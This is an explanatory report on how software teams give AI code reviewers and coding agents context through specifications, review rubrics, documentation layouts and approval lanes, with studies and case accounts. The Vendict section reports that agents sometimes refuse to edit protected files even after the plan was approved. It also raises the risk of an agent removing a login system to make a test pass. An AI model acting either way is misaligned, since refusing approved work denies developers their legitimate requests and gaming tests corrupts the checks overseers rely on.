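Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that AI review is circular when the reviewer has only the code. The reviewer can judge whether the code is consistent, but has nothing that specifies what the code should do. If the same model, or a similar one, wrote the code, they will also tend to miss the same mistakes. For example, if each misses 20% of all possible mistakes, both miss 4% when their misses are independent, but 20% when they miss the same ones.

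Zietsman tested this by planting one bug in each of several short functions and asking models to review them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. In a later experiment, the functions broke industry-specific conventions. The table shows how many of five reviews found each bug.

| Function | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
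|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped times as the official ones. Gemini found the error every time, so a review by another company's model can help when the missing fact is public. The bookshop's rule about packed orders was not public, so someone would have to supply it to any model reviewing the code.

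Tests written from the conventions caught every bug, but their author knew where the bugs were. Zietsman's experiments show that reviewers miss violations of rules they do not know. Wynter's experiment with planted violations, where a checker's findings roughly doubled the share of good repairs, also supports this. Because Zietsman planted the bugs, his experiments do not show that an author and a reviewer make the same mistakes.

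An accident in another of Zietsman's experiments is also suggestive. The functions' descriptions originally stated the correct conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to replace the descriptions to test a reviewer without a specification.

### What to show an AI reviewer

The reviewer should therefore receive the ticket, any specification, and the rules and design decisions that apply to the changed files. Zietsman cites a company trial by Wang and colleagues in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it worked from human-written specifications. This figure is a relative increase in adoption and does not show that the reviewer found more defects. Garg's human reviewers found no more faults with a specification than without one, but they could justify their findings better.

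Models can make unfounded review comments even when they have written requirements. Zietsman reports that Jin and Chen found that models often judge that correct code violates its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse. A reviewer should have to cite the requirement behind each comment and give an input that shows the fault.

Large projects also need a way to choose which review criteria to include. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a system that matches file paths to written checklists, so that a change to a database file always brings up the same criteria. The startup Vendict also gives its reviewer a written rubric. Style is best left to a linter, and the team should tell the reviewer so, because projects disagree on whether reviewers should check it. Among the instruction files with review rules that Zarzycki examined, 7.0% ask reviewers to check style and 7.7%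 tell them not to nitpick it.

The agent that wrote the code can also give reviewers context. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that reviewers of agents' security fixes were often unsure why the agent had chosen a design or whether it had tested the fix, and recommends attaching a short explanation and evidence of test runs. An explanation could also lead the reviewer to make the same mistake as the agent, so the bookshop might have the reviewer compare the code with the ticket before reading the explanation.

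The instructions for the bookshop's reviewer could be:

> Review this change against the ticket, CLAUDE.md and `docs/refund-queue.md`. For each problem, quote the requirement it breaks and give an input that shows the fault. If the ticket leaves something open, ask a question instead of reporting a fault. Search for existing functions that the new code duplicates. Ignore formatting, which the linter checks.

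Before passing a reported fault to the coding agent, the developer or the harness can run the code on the input. If the code handles it correctly, they can drop the comment, and if not, the input becomes a new test.

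## How do teams organise delivery so that agents can rely on it?

The bookshop now has an instruction file, a full ticket, a page of gift-card rules, protected tests and instructions for its reviewer. The team still has to decide where each of these belongs, who may change it, and how an agent can tell a current document from an abandoned one. In 2026 a startup, a team at OpenAI and a solo developer each published a detailed description of their arrangements. Each writer helped build the arrangement described, so the accounts are good evidence of how it works but weak evidence that it works better than another.

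### One feature through Vendict's process

Vendict, the startup whose process LeadDev described in August 2026, has ten engineers. All the code is in one repository, and documents go into folders according to how long they stay true:

- `docs/` describes the merged code as it is now and contains nothing planned.
- `plans/` holds future and active work.
- `docs/adr/` holds architecture decision records, which the team may mark as superseded but never deletes.

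The separation should stop an agent from reading a plan that people dropped months ago as a description of the software.

Every change also goes into one of four lanes, depending on its risk.

| Lane | Kind of work | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A | Most changes | The standard process |
| B | Changes with real design decisions | A specification and a plan first |
| C | Logins, data access, continuous integration settings | Two approvals, with the files' designated owners involved |
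| D | Experiments | Isolation from the main flow of work |

Under this process, the bookshop's gift cards would go in lane B because they involve many design decisions, and any part that changes who can read card numbers would go in lane C. If a developer labels a pull request as lane A but it touches files that need a higher lane, the review tool escalates it.

The developer first submits `spec.md` and `plan.md` in one pull request. Someone responsible for the product reviews the specification, which includes rules such as returning each part of a split payment to its source. An engineer reviews the plan, which covers the database tables and order of work. Vendict keeps the documents separate to avoid mixing up what to build, how to build it and who can approve it in a single discussion.

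After approval, an agent writes the code and starts four sub-agents, each with its own context. One designs tests from the acceptance criteria and parts of the plan, without access to the coding agent's reasoning. If the coding agent forgets that a balance must never fall below zero, the tests can still catch the mistake. When tests fail, another sub-agent decides whether the fault lies in the test, the code or the documents, and the coding agent has to accept the decision. Unclear cases go to a person. The other two sub-agents verify the work and run the linter. The coding agent gets three attempts to fix failing tests and two rounds of verification, then must stop and ask for help.

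The finished pull request should stay under 500 lines and may not exceed 1,000. Tests do not count towards these limits, because otherwise an agent could meet them by writing fewer tests. CodeRabbit (a commercial AI reviewer) and a human then review the pull request using the same rubric. They must check each claim against the current file and ask a question if they cannot confirm it. They must also read the decision records before calling any code redundant. A contradiction in the documentation always counts as at least a medium fault, since it can mislead every later session.

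### What Vendict reports

About 10% of the AI reviewer's findings are now false, down from about 30% at first. The team uses engineers' replies to the reviewer's comments to improve its instructions. LeadDev does not explain how the team counted false findings or how many defects the reviewer missed. Without the number of missed defects, the improvement is hard to interpret, because a reviewer can lower its share of false findings by reporting only obvious problems.

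The team also found that almost every critical issue came from the specification or from careless planning. This agrees with the experiments in which agents did far better with complete requirements. But Vendict's process removes many coding errors before a person looks at the change, so the remaining serious issues would tend to be planning errors anyway. The account covers one small team for about a month and has no comparison group.

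One rule bars agents from changing certain protected files without explicit approval, to prevent an agent from removing the login system to make a test pass. Approving a plan also approves the changes in it, but agents sometimes still refuse to edit those files, and reviewers sometimes flag the approved changes. The team prefers this overcaution to agents changing protected files without approval. It now expects review to be its next bottleneck, because agents produce small pull requests faster than people can read them.

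### A codebase written by Codex

*Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, Codex had produced about a million lines, including the tests, documentation and internal tools, in roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside the company had used the product.

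The team began with one large AGENTS.md and abandoned it for four reasons. The file took up space that the task and code needed, and when it marked everything as important, agents could not tell what mattered. It also went out of date quickly, and no program could check it. McMillan found that a file's length hardly affected compliance with a single rule, which casts some doubt on the first reason. The last two have more support, because teams rarely repair stale paths.

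OpenAI's AGENTS.md is now a table of contents of about 100 lines, and the detail is in `docs/`. That folder contains design documents marked as verified or not, product specifications, a database description generated from the code, and a file that grades the quality of each part of the product. Unlike Vendict, OpenAI keeps plans in `docs/`, but separates active plans from completed ones. Design decisions made on Slack also go into the repository.

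Programs check that the documents are current, follow the required structure and link to each other. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. Other programs enforce the layered architecture, which allows dependencies between layers in only one direction, and their error messages explain how to fix violations.

People do not have to review pull requests. Agents review each other's work and often merge their own changes, and few checks can block a merge, because the team thinks delays do more harm than mistakes that can be corrected quickly. This caused problems at first because Codex copied poor patterns already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote down some principles, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and scheduled agents to search for code that violated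 these principles.

Lopopolo estimates that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand, but nobody built it by hand for comparison. He adds that the results may not carry over to teams without a similar investment, and that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase stays coherent over years. Böckeler (2026) points out in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* that OpenAI sells Codex, so it benefits if people believe that agents can maintain large programs. Böckeler also finds nothing in the account about verifying that the software behaves correctly. Lopopolo does describe agents that start the application, reproduce a bug and record a video of the fix, but gives no figures for defects or failed releases.

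### Layered documents in Codified Context

The game described in *Codified Context* is the smallest of the three operations and has the most documentation for its size. Vasilopoulos, whose background is in chemistry, directed Claude Code in 283 sessions over 70 days of part-time work. The documents amount to about 26,200 lines, roughly a quarter as many as the code, in three layers:

1. A "constitution" of about 660 lines, which Claude Code loads in every session, contains conventions, build commands and known mistakes.
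2. Nineteen files, about 9,300 lines in total, each describe a specialist sub-agent, for example one for network code. A table in the constitution lists which specialist to use when certain files change.
3. Thirty-four specifications, each on one subsystem, are available through a search tool.

Most of this was a response to failures. The project had only a 100-line constitution for the first ten days. Vasilopoulos added the first specialists for networking and screen coordinates, the two areas where debugging sessions failed most often.

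The search tool also helped by revealing missing specifications. Before changing how the game drops items for players, Vasilopoulos searched for a specification and found none. The agent then read about ten source files to write one, and found old code that the change would have to deal with. Another specification explains which data the game saves permanently and which it keeps only between levels. Agents used it in 74 sessions over four weeks, and no bugs in the save system appeared, although it is unknown how many would have appeared without it.

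Upkeep took one to two hours a week, or 10 to 20 hours over the whole project. Most of that time went to asking Claude to update specifications in the same session as the code and to reviewing all documents every two weeks. Two specifications still misled agents, as described earlier. Duplication in the design makes such errors more likely, because more than half of each specialist's file consists of project facts, some of which also appear in the specifications. Vasilopoulos repeats them on purpose, having found that specialists made more mistakes when they had to look everything up. Vendict instead states each rule in one file, which all other files cite by path.

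### The three arrangements compared

| | Vendict | OpenAI | Codified Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always loaded | The main AGENTS.md and those for the relevant folders, about 19 in all | An AGENTS.md of about 100 lines | A constitution of about 660 lines |
| Who changes documents | The author of a change, with separate reviewers for specification and plan | Agents, with optional human review | Claude, at the developer's direction |
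| Automatic checks on documents | An AI reviewer reports contradictions | Programs check links, structure and freshness, and an agent looks for outdated text | A warning appears when code has changed and its specification has not |

All three keep their documents in the repository and load only part of them at the start. They differ most in what a person has to approve. At Vendict, people approve the specification, the plan and, for now, the code. OpenAI's engineers set the goals and need not approve anything after that. Vasilopoulos made every decision alone, and 87% of the sessions did not use the formal cycle of planning and review. A company that handles payments has more reason to copy Vendict's approvals, because OpenAI's practice of merging first and correcting later relies on mistakes being easy to reverse.

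Few projects go this far. *A Few Pages of Markdown*, discussed below, found no committed AI configuration in two thirds of its 441 company repositories. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) shows that most open-source projects that configure an agent have an instruction file, but only 7% to 13% define sub-agents, depending on the tool.

### Managing context the way teams manage code

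Debois (2026), in *The Context Development Lifecycle*, proposes a general method. Debois, who helped start the DevOps movement that joined software development with operations, argues that teams treat context as they treated code before version control. They copy it from blog posts, never test it and cannot tell when it goes out of date. The proposal has four stages:

- Generate: write down what people know, including business reasons as well as coding conventions. An agent may draft the text, but a person decides whether it is true.
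- Evaluate: define a task and the expected result, run an agent on it and improve the text until the agent succeeds.
- Distribute: publish shared instructions as versioned packages, so that a correction reaches every team that uses them. Teams should check these packages for security, since a malicious instruction could spread in the same way.
- Observe: look at what agents do in real work. A question from an agent points to a gap, and an odd choice points to an ambiguity.

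The three arrangements mostly lack the second stage. They check whether documents are current and whether code is correct, but none of the accounts describes running the same task with and without a document. In such a test for the bookshop, the team could ask an agent to add an endpoint that returns one order, then check that the order number is a string. They could run the task ten times after each change to the rule or the model and investigate any drop in successes.

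Distribution matters less for a small team like the bookshop's, which has one repository where Git already provides versions. In a company with fifty repositories, without a shared way to distribute rules, a corrected refund rule would need fifty edits. Someone would also need the authority to decide which rule applies when two teams' rules conflict.

Debois works for Tessl, which runs a registry for such packages, and offers no measurements. He calls managing context "not a solved problem" in the description of a 2026 talk, *Context Is the New Code*.

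### Configuration files and code quality

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing evidence from many teams in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. They took 509 open-source projects from an existing collection of projects that had begun to use coding agents, and sorted them by the AI configuration each had committed to its repository by November 2025. Of these, 236 had none. The other 273 had at least an instruction file or similar document, and some also had agent definitions or workflows.

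The researchers estimated the effect of agents by difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a project after it adopts agents and subtracts the change over the same period in similar projects that did not adopt them. The main results cover projects where an agent was the first AI tool. The quality measures came from SonarQube, a program that analyses source code. Its cognitive complexity score measures how hard code is to follow, and deeply nested conditions raise it.

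| Change after adopting agents | No configuration | Some configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings from the analysis | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Agents sped up projects both with and without configuration, but complexity rose about twice as much in those without it. On a logarithmic scale, the two increases are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. The difference is 0.187, with a standard error of √(0.118² + 0.077²), or about 0.14. By this rough calculation, the gap is 1.3 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 18% of the time. For the gap in warnings, the probability is about 40%. The real uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because the calculation treats the two estimates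 as independent although they share a control group.

A bigger problem is that most projects with configuration added it too late to guide the agent's first work. In the paper's main comparison, 182 projects had some configuration, but only 3.8% of them, about seven, had committed any before the agent arrived. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues think this makes the gap look smaller than it is, because some teams probably added rules in response to bad code. It could also make the gap look larger, since a well-run project that stays active has more time and reason to add an instruction file.

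The configured projects also differed from the start, with a median of 174 stars and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 and 87 for the others. The method removes differences that stay constant over time, but not changes that came along with the files, such as a switch to a better model or stricter review. The researchers suggest the gap may exist because the files restrain agents, reflect a disciplined team, or help a team learn. They cannot separate these explanations and present the result as a hypothesis.

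In their separate analysis of company repositories, 73.8% of the configuration files were never changed after the first commit, which makes the first explanation less convincing as a full account. If unmaintained files halve the growth in complexity, then either a little guidance has a large effect or the files are mostly a sign of teams that do other things well.

More elaborate setups were not clearly better on every measure. In the 40 projects with workflows for several agents, complexity did not rise detectably, but duplicated lines rose by 31.4%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that these projects use agents most heavily. OpenAI's team had to schedule clean-ups for the same kind of problem.

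### Survey evidence from DORA

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), by Google Cloud's DORA research group, surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July. Respondents who used AI more reported faster delivery, a reversal of the previous year's result. They also reported more instability, meaning releases that need an urgent repair or unplanned follow-up work. DORA describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths of good organisations and the faults of weak ones.

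The group tested 15 practices that might affect the benefits of AI and found evidence that seven do. One is giving AI tools access to internal company information, which Google Cloud describes as "context engineering". Where respondents reported more of this access, AI use was associated with larger gains in code quality and in their own effectiveness. Another is working in small batches, which was associated with better product performance and less friction, although people felt slightly less effective.

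These are respondents' ratings of their own work and organisation. Two of the four questions about internal information ask how often the respondent puts it into prompts or uses AI to retrieve it. People who find AI useful probably do both more often, so the measure partly reflects satisfaction with the tools. The summary calls the seven practices "proven to amplify" the benefits, but a later note in the survey says the results are comparisons, not demonstrated causes. No question covered instruction files or specifications, and the survey predates most of the models and practices in the three accounts above.

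### The sceptical case

A sceptic would call most of this ordinary good engineering under a new name. LeadDev notes that four of Vendict's five goals, including small changes and a main branch that is always ready to release, will be familiar from DORA's earlier research. Decision records and separating author from reviewer also predate coding agents. One reader reaction in jedi.be's *The Context Development Lifecycle* traces the idea to Peter Naur's 1985 paper "Programming as Theory Building", which argued that programming is mainly about building a shared understanding.

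If so, the reported benefits may come from the teams themselves. Engineers who write careful specifications probably also test carefully, choose better models and notice problems sooner. DORA's survey quotes a book's account of an AI pilot at Adidas, which found productivity gains of 20% to 30% in teams with fast feedback and independent systems, and little or no gain in teams that depended on a slow central system. Published accounts are also a biased sample, because teams whose new process failed have little reason to write about it.

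This objection weakens claims about the value of a whole process. It applies less to the individual parts, because the evidence for several of them comes from controlled experiments, such as Zhu and colleagues' test of written rules, and differences between teams cannot explain those results.

Whether a practice is new matters less to a team deciding what to do than to a researcher estimating effects. An old practice can become more valuable when agents write the code, because an unattended agent has no colleague to ask. Debois says developers now have a selfish reason to write things down, because they see the result in their own agent's next attempt.

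### A small version for the bookshop

The bookshop's developers could begin with small pull requests, tests on every change, and one folder that describes only what the software does now. All three would be worth having even if the sceptic is right. The note on the refund queue goes in `docs/adr/`. The gift-card plan goes in `plans/`, and the gift-card rules move to `docs/` when the feature ships. Two lanes are probably enough at first, one for ordinary changes and one for anything that touches payments or customer data, which would need a second reviewer and a written specification.

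Teams can add agent-specific measures later, when a problem calls for them. A limit of three repair attempts takes one line in CLAUDE.md, or a hook if agents ignore the line. Separate sub-agents for tests and failures take more resources to set up and run, so the team might reserve them for the payments lane. A specialist agent for refunds makes sense once developers have explained the queue to an agent twice, which is also when Vasilopoulos advises writing an explanation down.
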